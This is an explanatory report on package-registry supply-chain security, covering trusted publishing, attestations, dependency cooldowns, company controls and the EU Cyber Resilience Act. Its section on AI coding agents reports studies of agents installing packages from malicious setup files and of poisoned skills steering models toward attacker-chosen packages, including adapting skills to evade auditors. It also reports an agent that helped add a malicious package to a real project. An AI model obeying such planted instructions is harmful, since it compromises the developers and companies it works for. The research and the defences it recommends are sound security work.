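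### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing gets rid of the stored token altogether. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and npm, RubyGems and crates.io (the registry for the Rust language) have since adopted it, according to the abstract of EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), a conference talk. A release goes through these steps:

1. The maintainer logs in to the registry once and names the repository and the workflow, or set of pipeline instructions, that may publish the package.
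2. When a release job starts, the service that runs it, such as GitHub Actions, gives the job a signed identity statement. This includes the names of the repository and the workflow.
3. The job sends the statement to the registry. The registry checks the signature, compares the names with the maintainer's settings and makes sure that nobody has used this statement before.
4. If everything matches, the registry gives the job a short-lived upload credential.
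5. The job uploads the release, which the registry can now tie to that repository and workflow.

The credential's lifetime varies by registry. On Hex.pm, the registry for Elixir and Erlang, it expires after 15 minutes and works for only one package, according to *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026). Some other registries have not yet adopted the system. On November 30, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed it for Apple's Swift language, whose package manager still supports only long-lived credentials.

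The single-use check in step 3 is easy to get slightly wrong. During an audit, the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in PyPI's check (PyPI, 2026). PyPI kept a record of each used statement for only five seconds after it expired, but accepted statements for up to 30 seconds after they expired. In the 25 seconds between those limits, someone who had copied a used statement could have used it again. PyPI has fixed the flaw.

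The attacks on LiteLLM and TanStack exploited a weakness in the design. The registry can verify which pipeline is publishing a release, but not who is controlling that pipeline.

An unused trusted publishing setting is also a risk because it still grants permission to publish. npm now cancels any new setting that has not produced a successful release within 48 hours, as Smith reported in October in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (2026).

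Hex.pm has gone furthest in dealing with hijacked pipelines. It can hold a pipeline's release until a person approves it with a fresh two-factor code, and does so by default for new packages. An attacker who controlled only the pipeline couldn't publish a release unless a maintainer approved it out of habit. npm also offers this kind of staging, but mainly for projects that can't use trusted publishing. PyPI plans something similar, but in July it was still waiting for the Python community to agree on a standard.

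### What an attestation proves

PyPI began accepting provenance attestations in November 2024. Each attestation is a signature that ties a file's hash to an identity, usually a pipeline. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that the system's designers reused the identities from trusted publishing so that maintainers would not have to manage signing keys. PyPI checks every attestation on upload and rejects any it cannot verify. It had learned from PGP, an older signature system in which many uploaded signatures could not be verified, according to PyPI (2024).

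PyPI supports two kinds, and they prove different things.

| Question about a file | PyPI Publish attestation | SLSA Build Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same file that the pipeline signed? | Yes | Yes |
| Which trusted publisher uploaded it? | Yes | No |
| Which version of the source code went in, and where did the build run? | No | Yes |
| Did anyone review the code? | No | No |
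| Is the code safe? | No | No |
| Are the maintainers honest, or the same people as last year? | No | No |

An attestation is good evidence that a release did not come from an impostor publishing from outside the project's build service, but it does not show that the maintainer is honest. That evidence also depends on the build service being secure, because an intruder who controls the build job can change the files before the job signs them.

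Attestations also help after an attack. Martin-Jones notes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators of the Ultralytics hijack could trace the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations.

Attestations could also help if someone broke into a registry, because a public log outside the registry holds a copy of each one. On November 23, 2026, an attacker ran commands on Hex.pm's web servers, sending 69 requests in 13 minutes, according to Nesbitt's round-up of November 28. Hex.pm checked its packages against its own checksums and audit log and found that the packages were unchanged. With attestations in an outside log, users could make much the same comparison without relying on the registry's records.

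Few users seem to understand these checks. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) paid for interviews with maintainers, security researchers and people who install packages. *Clearer Security Signals* (OpenSSF, 2026) reports that less experienced users often lacked the background to interpret the technical details, and that most cared more about a package's usefulness than its security.

PyPI redesigned its project pages in response. Since November 6, each project has had a Security tab that shows whether every file in a release has an attestation. PyPI's announcement of the redesign (2026) stresses that a release without attestations is not necessarily malicious, and that this is normal for older releases. PyPI also displays a warning in four situations:

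- Only some of a release's files have attestations.
- The files in one release come from different repositories or build systems.
- A release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one.
- A project that used to provide attestations has stopped.

The last warning would apply to a direct upload like the fake Axios release, but it appears on a web page that somebody who types `pip install` has no reason to open.

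### How many projects and installers use them

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects were using trusted publishing. Those projects are only about 7% of the 717,280 packages PyPI had in June 2026, according to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026). Many PyPI packages are dormant, so the share of new uploads is a better guide to adoption. In 2025, trusted publishers accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded, and 17% of uploads included an attestation. These percentages are shares of files, so a project that publishes dozens of files per release has more weight than one that publishes a single file. They are also a year old, and adoption has probably risen since the spring attacks.

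Nobody seems to have published a count of installations that verify attestations, but for Python the number is probably very small. *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, in a May 2026 version from the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, described verification during installation as still to come. Until that arrived, the main check was a person reading the changes to a project's lock file and noticing that a publisher's identity had changed or disappeared. A separate command-line tool can verify a downloaded file, but its developers intend it for experiments.

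Other installers are further ahead:

- Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux machines, began enforcing a policy on attestations in late November.
- mise, a tool that manages developers' other tools, added an optional check for those it gets from npm. It covers only the tool's own package, so a hijacked dependency would get through.
- pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a setting called `trustPolicy` that can reject a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones. Nesbitt reports that pnpm recently fixed a bug that could cause it to skip this check.

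PyPI verifies each attestation once, on upload, and most Python developers rely on that check. It protects them from forged attestations, but PyPI also accepts releases that have none.

### Quarantine after publication

Both registries deal with most malware after it becomes available. When PyPI quarantines a project, the project's page shows only a warning banner (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*).

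PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The most complicated took up to four days. That is fast for a small team. Mike Fiedler is the only full-time safety employee and works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. However, both LiteLLM hijacks lasted less than four hours.

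Automatic scanning before publication would be faster, but false alarms are a serious obstacle. Developers uploaded 3.9 million files to PyPI in 2025. A scanner that wrongly flagged one file in a thousand would have produced about 3,900 false alarms, nearly twice the number of reports the team handled that year.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether 13 AI models could detect malware in a sample of 103 files, ten from malicious packages and 93 from harmless ones. The models caught most of the malware but often flagged safe packages too. Their F1 scores, which reflect both kinds of error, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The test used small packages and included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of what a registry could achieve with those. The researchers recommend using models to choose packages for human review.

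npm already scans every new version and has people review what the scanner finds, according to *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain Across GitHub*, an unofficial summary of a GitHub post. Human review prevents the scanner from blocking honest publishers, but it takes time.

Security scanners may also check a different list of dependencies from the one pip uses. The Trail of Bits audit found that PyPI stores two lists for each package, one from the upload form and one from inside the package file, and never compares them. An attacker could list a malicious dependency only in the file. Pip would install it, but a scanner that read the list from the upload form would miss it. In April, PyPI accepted this risk for now because a fix would affect a core part of its upload system.

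### When a project changes hands

An owner on either registry can transfer a project without asking the registry to approve the new owner. Since July 31, npm has required a live two-factor check for any change of maintainers. The check stops a thief who has only a token, but not a willing seller like the seller of Essential Plugin.

PyPI has mainly tried to ensure that the right people gain and lose access. The audit found two serious faults in the organisation accounts that companies and large projects use. Any member of an organisation could invite a new owner. When an organisation transferred a project, its old team kept full access to that project, and the new organisation could not see this in PyPI's settings. A company could therefore have bought a package without knowing that the seller's staff could still publish releases. PyPI fixed both faults and found from its records that no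 past transfer had left such access in place.

Claiming an abandoned name takes more effort. Under PEP 541, PyPI's policy on names, a project counts as abandoned if PyPI's staff cannot reach the owner, there has been no release for 12 months, and the owner shows no activity on the project's home page. The person who wants the name must show that they tried to contact the owner and have already improved a copy of the software, and that publishing under a new name would not be good enough. PyPI handled more than 500 name requests in 2025 and cut the wait for a first response from nine months to less than a week.

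These conditions would probably have discouraged right9ctrl, who took over event-stream, but not someone as patient as XZ's Jia Tan.

No major package registry appears to tell users when a project changes owner. npm's new alert about a changed e-mail address goes to the account holder rather than to users. PyPI's warning about a changed repository or workflow comes closest, but a buyer who kept the seller's repository and workflow would not trigger it, and an honest company that renamed itself might. Users can look up who maintains a package, but to notice a change they would have to keep checking and remember the earlier names.

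Registries could fairly easily add a notice of ownership changes, at least when a new account gains control. Like the notices proposed for WordPress plugins, these would miss some sales. But an automated tool could use them to hold back new releases until someone had looked at them, which would be more useful than sending a message to millions of people.

### Who does the extra work

Stricter rules create work for maintainers, most of whom are unpaid. When npm abolished its old tokens, every project that used them had to create new ones or rebuild its release process. heise's *After major attack* quotes GitHub as acknowledging that "these changes require effort from the community". GitHub also gave poor notice when it brought the deadline forward from mid-November 2025 to the start of the month, and some maintainers received the e-mail three days after the first changes had begun. GitHub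 then moved the deadline to November 19 and cancelled the tokens in December.

Under the 90-day limit, maintainers who keep using tokens must replace them at least four times a year. Outside funders paid for PyPI's audit and support its security engineer, but that money does not go to the volunteers who have to change their pipelines.

Another developer, amluto, argued in an online discussion of *PyPI in 2025* that trusted publishing is an unnecessarily complicated way to show that a file came from a particular GitHub workflow, and that someone with stolen GitHub credentials could probably tamper with the workflow anyway. The second point proved correct at LiteLLM. But a stolen token is easier to use than a hijacked pipeline, so preventing token theft is still worthwhile.

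Dependence on a few hosting companies is a harder criticism to answer. A registry has to decide whose identity statements to accept, and it naturally starts with the services that most projects use. When PyPI introduced attestations, developers who hosted their code elsewhere asked in the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations* how they could take part. Even the manual method available at the time needed GitHub Actions. PyPI has since extended attestations to every service that it accepts for trusted publishing, and it lets organisations register their own identity systems. It requires neither attestations nor trusted publishing, so a developer can still upload a release from a laptop.

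npm has been slower to open up. In late 2025 it accepted only GitHub Actions and GitLab. CircleCI, a competing build service, said that it had already made the necessary changes and was waiting for npm's approval. GitHub owns one of the two services that were accepted and also decides which competitors may join. There is no evidence that it delayed CircleCI to gain customers, but it plainly has a commercial interest in the outcome.

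From January 2027, maintainers of projects whose build service lacks npm's approval will have to approve every automated release by hand. This will annoy those who publish often and put them at a disadvantage compared with maintainers on GitHub. But it may also make their projects more secure, because an intruder who takes over the pipeline will still need a person to approve the release.

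## What an organisation can do about the code and models it lets in

Registries publish most releases without vetting their contents, so a company has to decide for itself what to install. For example, a small company might have a product that answers customers' questions about their documents. The product calls several paid AI models through the LiteLLM gateway, uses Axios in its web pages, and finds the relevant documents with a small open model from Hugging Face. Attackers hijacked both LiteLLM and Axios in 2026, and a stranger could take over the model's name if its author deleted their account.

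### A list of components, with a name beside each

An organisation should start with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every component in its product. The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require one for many products. The list doesn't prevent attacks, but it saves time after one. When LiteLLM 1.107.0 turned out to be malicious, a company with a current list could search it for that version, while others had to ask every developer.

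| Component | What the list should record | How the company fixes the version |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Version, file hashes, indirect dependencies, accounts that can publish it, keys it holds | Lock file with hashes, or the hash of the Docker image |
| Axios | Version, file hashes, indirect dependencies, accounts that can publish it | Lock file, installed with `npm ci`, which accepts only what the file lists |
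| Search model | Hugging Face account, commit identifier, file hashes, tokenizer and any adapter | Full commit identifier, plus the company's own copy |

A tool can generate most of this list, but it should check the installed files as well as the declared dependencies, because packages sometimes use others without declaring them. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a second list for the outside tools in the build pipeline. Such a list could have helped LiteLLM's developers in March, when they had pinned the packages in their Docker image but not the scanner that inspected their code. Developers' laptops belong on a list too, since the engineer who discovered that attack had received LiteLLM through a code editor plug-in.

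Each entry needs a named owner who reads the security notices, decides on updates and knows what would break without the component. One person might own LiteLLM and another Axios, each with a deputy to cover holidays. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute for a named owner. LiteLLM's staff flagged a leaked key for cancellation in May 2026, but the key still worked in October, apparently because no one had been assigned to cancel it.

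### New dependencies and the Rust attack of August 2026

An organisation can't read every line of every update, so its approval rule should focus on changes that attackers often need to make, such as adding a dependency.

On August 20, 2026, an attacker used David Roundy's account to publish malicious versions of three Rust packages he maintains: arrayref, internment and append-only-vec. Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, wrote for Rust's security team that the maintainer's computer or credentials had probably been compromised. The new arrayref contained little that looked harmful, but it depended on another package, `proc-macro1`, whose build script downloaded and ran malware when a developer compiled a project. The attacker also withdrew recent genuine versions of arrayref, which would have steered new installations towards the malicious one.

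The malicious version of arrayref added the crate's first new dependency in ten years, according to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*. The malicious versions of Axios and event-stream also worked through a new dependency. Requiring a person to approve any package new to the dependency tree, including indirect dependencies, would have drawn attention to all three attacks.

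The person approving a package should find out who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether its name imitates a better-known one. They should also check what it runs during installation and whether the product needs it. For example, `proc-macro1` was only hours old, and its name was one digit away from that of a popular package, `proc-macro2`. But these checks would have missed both malicious LiteLLM releases of March, because the attackers put their code in LiteLLM itself.

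Pinning worked well in the Rust attack. The malicious arrayref received 2,285 downloads before its removal, less than 10% of the package's traffic. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) attributes this to most users having older versions in their lock files. For LiteLLM in March, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Rust's standard tool writes a lock file automatically, which probably explains much of the difference.

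### An internal mirror

An internal mirror is a server where the company keeps its own copies of packages and models. Developers and build machines download from the mirror, and only the mirror contacts PyPI, npm or Hugging Face. The company can then apply its waiting period and block a bad release in one place. It also keeps the search model if the author deletes the original. Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies not to let Python projects download directly from PyPI.

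A mirror can also keep malware that the original registry has removed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, found more than 4,500 of them on major public mirrors of PyPI. The company therefore has to check its own mirror for removed packages and stop serving them.

Developers who install packages through a company mirror must also configure pip carefully. Pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds a second registry without removing the first, and pip selects the highest version number from either. If the company has a private package called `docsearch`, an attacker could publish a `docsearch` on PyPI with the version number 99, and pip would select the attacker's. The `--index-url` option avoids this by replacing PyPI with the mirror, provided that the mirror doesn't fetch public packages under the company's private names.

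### The arithmetic of a three-day wait

The right-hand column below shows how much of a three-day wait (72 hours) was still left when each malicious release became unavailable.

| Malicious release | Time available | Time left on a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026, by the company's estimate | about 40 minutes | 71 h 20 min |
| arrayref | 86 minutes | 70 h 34 min |
| internment | 90 minutes | 70 h 30 min |
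| LiteLLM, October 2026, on PyPI | 1 h 44 min | 70 h 16 min |
| append-only-vec | 107 minutes | 70 h 13 min |
| LiteLLM, March 2026, by PyPI's records | 2 h 32 min | 69 h 28 min |
| Axios 1.14.1 | 2 h 54 min | 69 h 6 min |
| Essential Plugin | 242 days | none; the wait had ended 239 days earlier |

The rule would have blocked every case except Essential Plugin, each with more than 69 hours to spare. A wait of half a day would have been enough for the cases it blocked. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* makes the same calculation for Axios and for s1ngularity, an attack on npm users that lasted about four hours. But it calls 12 hours an aggressive minimum and notes that the usual advice is a week.

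*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes William Woodruff's review of ten prominent attacks, in which attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them. Woodruff recommended waiting seven days before adopting a new release and estimated that this would cut exposure by 80% to 90%. There is a case for waiting longer, because these are mostly attacks that somebody noticed quickly. The malicious versions of ctx, for example, lasted about ten days.

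No practical wait before installing a new release would stop the most patient attackers. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer and compromised build systems. Including build systems seems too pessimistic, because the October LiteLLM release came from a compromised pipeline and a three-day wait would easily have blocked it.

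Waiting periods are fairly new as a security measure. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay. Renovate did so because npm let publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. The study examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and found that 135 (9%) adopted the tool's waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Most chose seven days, and few set different delays for large and small updates. GitHub made a three-day wait the default in July 2026.

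Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, so a developer who types an install command can still get a release that is minutes old. The company should therefore set the same waiting period on its mirror or in its installers, and npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv all have a setting for this. It should then test the setting by trying to install a package released that day. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that had no waiting period because its developers had written `default` where the tool expected `default-days`.

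### The cost in late security fixes

Suppose the company's components receive 12 urgent security fixes a year. If the company waited three days before installing every update, without exception, the delays would add up to 36 days a year of running software with a flaw that its makers had already fixed. With a seven-day wait, they would add up to 84 days.

Those days are dangerous because attackers often exploit serious flaws within 24 hours, as Patchstack found for WordPress, and AI can speed up their work.

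But many projects take far longer than three days to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that projects using Java packages usually missed the chance to install a fix early, even when it came out before the flaw was publicly announced. Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. A waiting period makes little difference to such projects, but a company that normally installs fixes on the same day would lose a real advantage.

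The company therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. It might allow one when all of these conditions hold:

- A vulnerability database or another source outside the project describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it.
- The product uses the affected code in a way that an attacker could reach.
- The component's owner and one other person have compared the fix with the installed version and found no new dependency, installation script or outside address that they can't explain.
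- The exception covers one exact version and file hash. Any other new packages still have to wait.

The comparison matters because an attacker could present malware as an urgent fix. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article noted that anyone can issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, and someone who has hijacked a project's GitHub account can write a convincing announcement there. If nobody can make the comparison right away, the company can sometimes switch off the affected feature until someone does.

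If reviewing each fix takes four hours, 12 fixes add two days of exposure a year, compared with 36 days under the strict rule. The reduction is worthwhile, but it requires reviewers to be available at short notice.

Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's guide *Tame Dependabot* (2024, since updated) warns that this exception for security updates works only if the project has turned on security updates, security alerts and the dependency graph. Without those settings, a company's security fixes could be delayed too.

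### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Cal Paterson's essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026) argues that people who wait before installing new releases are using everyone else as unpaid testers. Those who install a malicious release immediately are harmed, and those who waited benefit from the warning. If everybody waited three days, the malware might go unnoticed for three days and then reach them all at once.

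In an online discussion that carlana opened about the essay, Woodruff replied that security companies do most of the testing, scanning new releases because they want to be first to find malware. Woodruff cited the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks as "detected by scanning parties, not by users being victimized". That description is at best incomplete for the March attack on LiteLLM, since the first report to PyPI apparently came from the engineer whose laptop had crashed.

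Other cases support Woodruff better. Trend Micro reports that automated scanners flagged the malicious Axios dependency within minutes. In July, the security company Socket flagged a hijacked release of the npm package jscrambler six minutes after it was published, according to The Hacker News' *Package Security*.

In the Rust attack, the researchers at Nextron Systems who first found `proc-macro1` reported it at 07:15 UTC, the same minute the attacker published the malicious `arrayref`. Socket's *Popular Rust Crates Compromised in Build-Time Supply Chain Attack* says the company's AI scanner flagged `proc-macro1` independently at 07:29:50. The other two malicious packages appeared at 07:34 and 07:37. Most of the exposure came from the time it took to confirm the report, trace the affected packages and remove them.

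Socket sells scanning, so it has an interest in telling this story. But the Rust Project's *crates.io Postmortem* (2023) describes a case in which scanners found malicious packages apparently without anyone first being harmed. A security company reported several packages, and the download records suggested that only scanners and mirrors had ever fetched them.

Users still find malware. In December 2025, Matthias Zepper of Sweden's National Genomics Infrastructure reported three Rust packages that imitated a genuine tool and tried to steal credentials, according to the Rust Project's *crates.io* (2026). Developers also noticed the Ultralytics cryptocurrency miner, an odd warning from event-stream and the slow logins caused by the XZ backdoor.

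The objection is only partly right. Even if every company waited, scanners could still find malware that acts during installation or contacts a suspicious address. They are weaker against code that stays hidden until someone uses it in a particular way, and universal waiting could delay its discovery. Attackers could also write malware that stays dormant for a week. In practice, some people will always install new releases at once. A company uneasy about relying on them could run new versions on an isolated machine with no real keys and report anything strange.

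Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine each one in that time, and the registry could tell the maintainers of the pending release, which would alert anyone whose account had been hijacked. WordPress.org's six-hour delay is a short version of this. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. A queue also needs a fast route for security fixes, and the registry would have to decide who may use it.

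### Builds with few secrets and little internet access

When a malicious package gets past these rules, the damage depends on what data it can read and where it can send that data. The organisation should run each build on a fresh machine that it deletes afterwards. The job that tests the code needs no publishing credentials or customer data, and the job that publishes should receive a credential that expires within minutes.

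The build machine should also be able to contact only a short list of addresses, such as the internal mirror and the company's code host. Such a list would have blocked the March LiteLLM malware from sending stolen keys to the attackers' own servers. It would have been less effective against the worm of August 2026, which stored stolen data in public GitHub repositories, because a build machine usually needs to reach GitHub.

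Turning off installation scripts blocks another common way for malicious packages to run code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of the malicious Python packages it detected acted during installation. Recent versions of npm's installer already block installation scripts, and pip can refuse packages that arrive as source code and need a build program. Neither setting would have stopped the LiteLLM releases, which ran their malicious code after installation.

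The running gateway is harder to protect because it needs live keys for the model providers. The company can give it keys that nothing else uses, set a spending limit on each, and let it contact only those providers and the company's own systems.

### Watching for a new owner

No major registry tells users when a package changes hands, so the company must check for itself. Its bill of materials already records who can publish LiteLLM and Axios. A small program can compare the current names with that record every week. If a new name appears, the company holds back further updates until the component's owner finds out why.

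For Essential Plugin, a weekly check would have given about 12 weeks' notice. But it would miss a buyer who kept using the seller's account, and it would produce many alerts about harmless changes. The company could start with the packages it chose directly and add their dependencies if the alerts are manageable.

Vanderlee and Carrera also advise companies to check whether the web domains in maintainers' e-mail addresses have expired. For the search model, the program should confirm that the original Hugging Face account still exists and that Hugging Face is not redirecting requests for it to another name. Pinning protects the company in the meantime, so it does not need to react within minutes.

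### A plan for cancelling keys, and a rehearsal

An organisation will sometimes have to assume that an attacker has every key on a machine. It then needs a plan that identifies those keys, who can cancel each one and what will stop working when they do. In October, the LiteLLM attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within hours of a release that came out before dawn in California. The plan therefore has to work at night, even if the person who knows the passwords is unavailable.

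A reasonable order is to disconnect the affected machine, check whether the malware reacts to cancelled tokens, create new keys from a clean computer, cancel the old keys, and then test whether the old keys still work. The malware check comes before any keys are cancelled because some versions of the Shai-Hulud worm destroy files when a stolen token stops working. Testing the old keys would have exposed LiteLLM's forgotten key months before anyone misused it.

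Signing keys need extra planning because revoking one affects users. In August 2026 Mozilla revoked the key that signed Firefox and Thunderbird downloads for Linux, after someone had put an unencrypted copy in a private company repository. The Hacker News reports that Mozilla found no sign of outside access. Once users imported the revocation, older downloads signed with that key also failed the check. Mozilla accepted this disruption, whereas OpenAI delayed revoking its Mac certificate for several weeks to avoid a similar problem. A company should decide in advance whether it would accept the disruption or delay, and draft the message to its users.

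Twice a year, the company could replace one of LiteLLM's live keys without warning the person on duty, and time how long the replacement takes. The first rehearsal will probably reveal a key that nobody had listed.

### AI agents that install packages

Many developers now ask an AI coding agent to set up a project, and the agent reads the instructions and installs what they list. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether agents notice when those instructions are malicious. They ran each of 12 scenarios on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands. Each agent got an ordinary request to read the files, install everything and check that it worked. A warning after installation counted as a failure, because malicious code could already have run.

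The table adds up the results of all nine combinations for some of the tests.

| What the setup files contained | Runs in which the agent caught it in time |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package's name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry, named only in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
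| A version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

The agents were good at recognising wrong names but poor at questioning where a package came from. The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught an untrusted registry on the internet in none of ten runs with Claude Code, but in all ten with Copilot CLI. A company therefore can't infer much about its own setup from a test of the same model in another harness, and newer models may do better.

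Warnings helped only with the danger they mentioned. A detailed warning about sources raised detection of the hidden registry from zero to 93% in OpenAI's Codex, but did not improve detection of versions with known flaws. Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a fixed check that examines the name, source and version before an install command runs. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tested, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. They had built it with those scenarios in mind, so it may do worse on new ones. It also covers only `pip install` commands, so it misses packages installed in other ways.

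An attacker can also use a skill to influence which packages an agent chooses. A skill is a file of standing instructions that an agent loads for many tasks, and developers often download skills written by strangers. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered skills to favor a package of their choice and gave them to five open models along with harmless programming tasks. On the main set of tasks, the models named that package in 35% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. On tasks taken from real programmers' questions, the range was 21% to 72%.

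None of three conventional scanners identified the altered skills as malicious, though one rated them low risk. One of four AI-based auditors flagged them, as did a service that ran them in an isolated environment. After the researchers used feedback from that auditor and the service to adapt a skill, the auditor passed it and the service rated it only suspicious. The study didn't test commercial agents, and it measured whether a model's output named the package, not whether anyone installed it.

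This kind of mistake has already happened outside a laboratory. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how an AI agent helped add a malicious package, which North Korean hackers had reportedly uploaded, to a genuine cryptocurrency trading project.

The company could set these limits on its agents:

- An agent works in a disposable container with no production keys, and the network lets it download packages only from the internal mirror. An instruction to use another registry then fails whether or not the agent notices anything wrong.
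- It may install what the lock file lists. It can propose a new package, but a person has to approve it, and the waiting period still applies.
- A fixed check of names, sources and known flaws runs before any installation.
- Skills need an owner, a pinned version and approval, just as packages do. The reviewer should look up every package that a skill mentions.

These rules will slow agents down, particularly on new projects. A developer who only wants to experiment could skip the approvals in a container with no company code or keys.

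### How well AI-based package checking works

AI can also help the company inspect packages, although false alarms have been a problem for years. PyPI tried automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning detector whose sensitivity users can adjust. Over 37 days and 91,949 PyPI packages, the detector on a cautious setting averaged 2.48 malicious packages found and 2.18 false alarms a day.

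The researchers used a much more sensitive setting of their detector for a large software company that relied on 1,596 packages, and it raised 1.24 false alarms a day. If the number of false alarms is proportional to the number of packages, a small company with 150 would have to examine one about every nine days, which seems manageable. But attackers can adapt. When the researchers disguised malicious code without changing what it did, it got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training their own detector on such examples made it 2.5 times as robust.

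*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tests a package in the way a particular product uses it. An AI model writes short programs that call the same functions as the product. Preflight runs them in an isolated container and, where it can, compares the package's behaviour with that of an earlier version. New network connections or newly started programs count against the package. Fixed rules made the final decisions in these tests.

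The researchers tested Preflight on malicious releases from four real attacks, one of them in two different uses. It flagged four of the five cases and raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages. It did not flag LiteLLM 1.82.7 in a program that used it only as a library, where the malicious gateway code never ran. That result was accurate for that program but would be dangerous if its developers later started the gateway. Preflight did flag the release when it was used to run the gateway, as the company in this example does.

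One of the four successes is less convincing because two of the three suspicious connections belonged to the test environment. Five cases are also too few to estimate how often Preflight would miss an attack. For now, tools like these are best used to decide which updates a person should look at during the waiting period, and a clean result isn't a good reason to shorten that period.

### Where a five-person team should start

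A team of five can't introduce all of this at once. The first steps should be the ones that need little upkeep:

1. Record exact versions and hashes for all packages in lock files, build only from those files, and fix the search model to one commit.
2. Set a waiting period of three to seven days in every installer and in Dependabot, turn on security updates, and test that the installers refuse a new release.
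3. Remove production keys from laptops and build jobs. Give LiteLLM its own keys with spending limits, write down who can cancel each key, and practise on one of them.
4. Move coding agents into containers that have no production keys.

The first two mostly involve changing settings. The third will probably take longest, because old keys tend to be in places nobody remembers, but it also limits the harm from attacks that outlast any waiting period.

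A tool can then generate the bill of materials, and the team can check by hand once a month who publishes LiteLLM, Axios and the model. An internal mirror can wait until the team has time to maintain it, since a neglected one may keep serving packages that PyPI has removed. Until then, the team should at least keep its own copy of the model.

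## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the question of who answers for volunteers' code

The Cyber Resilience Act, an October 2024 EU law, makes a company that sells a digital product responsible for the security of all the software inside it, including code that volunteers wrote. It gives the volunteers no duties. The United States has no equivalent general law, and its federal government relies mostly on purchasing rules and voluntary guidance.

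### Who has duties under the Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It assigns duties by role.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who commercially markets a product under their own name, even free of charge | Secure design, due diligence over components, security fixes (usually for at least five years), reports of attacks |
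| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as some foundations | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting |
| Volunteer | A contributor to someone else's project, or the owner of a project that makes no money | None |
| Registry | A service that only hosts other people's packages | None merely for hosting them |

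A project can count as commercial without charging for its software. Selling other services through it may be enough, and so may accepting donations beyond its costs in order to make a profit. A grant from a company does not by itself make a project commercial. LiteLLM's developers sell an enterprise release, so they would probably be manufacturers for at least that product. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils in his spare time, would have had no duties. He could not have been a steward either, because a steward must be a legal entity such as a company or foundation.

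Many AI products fall outside the Act because customers use them only through a website. The Act covers an online service if a product can't work without it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service, as with the servers behind a phone app. NIS2, a separate EU law on network security, covers cloud services run by medium-sized and large companies.

The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, the date given in NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They also cover products already on sale. The other main duties start on December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gave both dates in July 2026, when the Commission issued non-binding guidance with 67 examples. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover,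 whichever is higher. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

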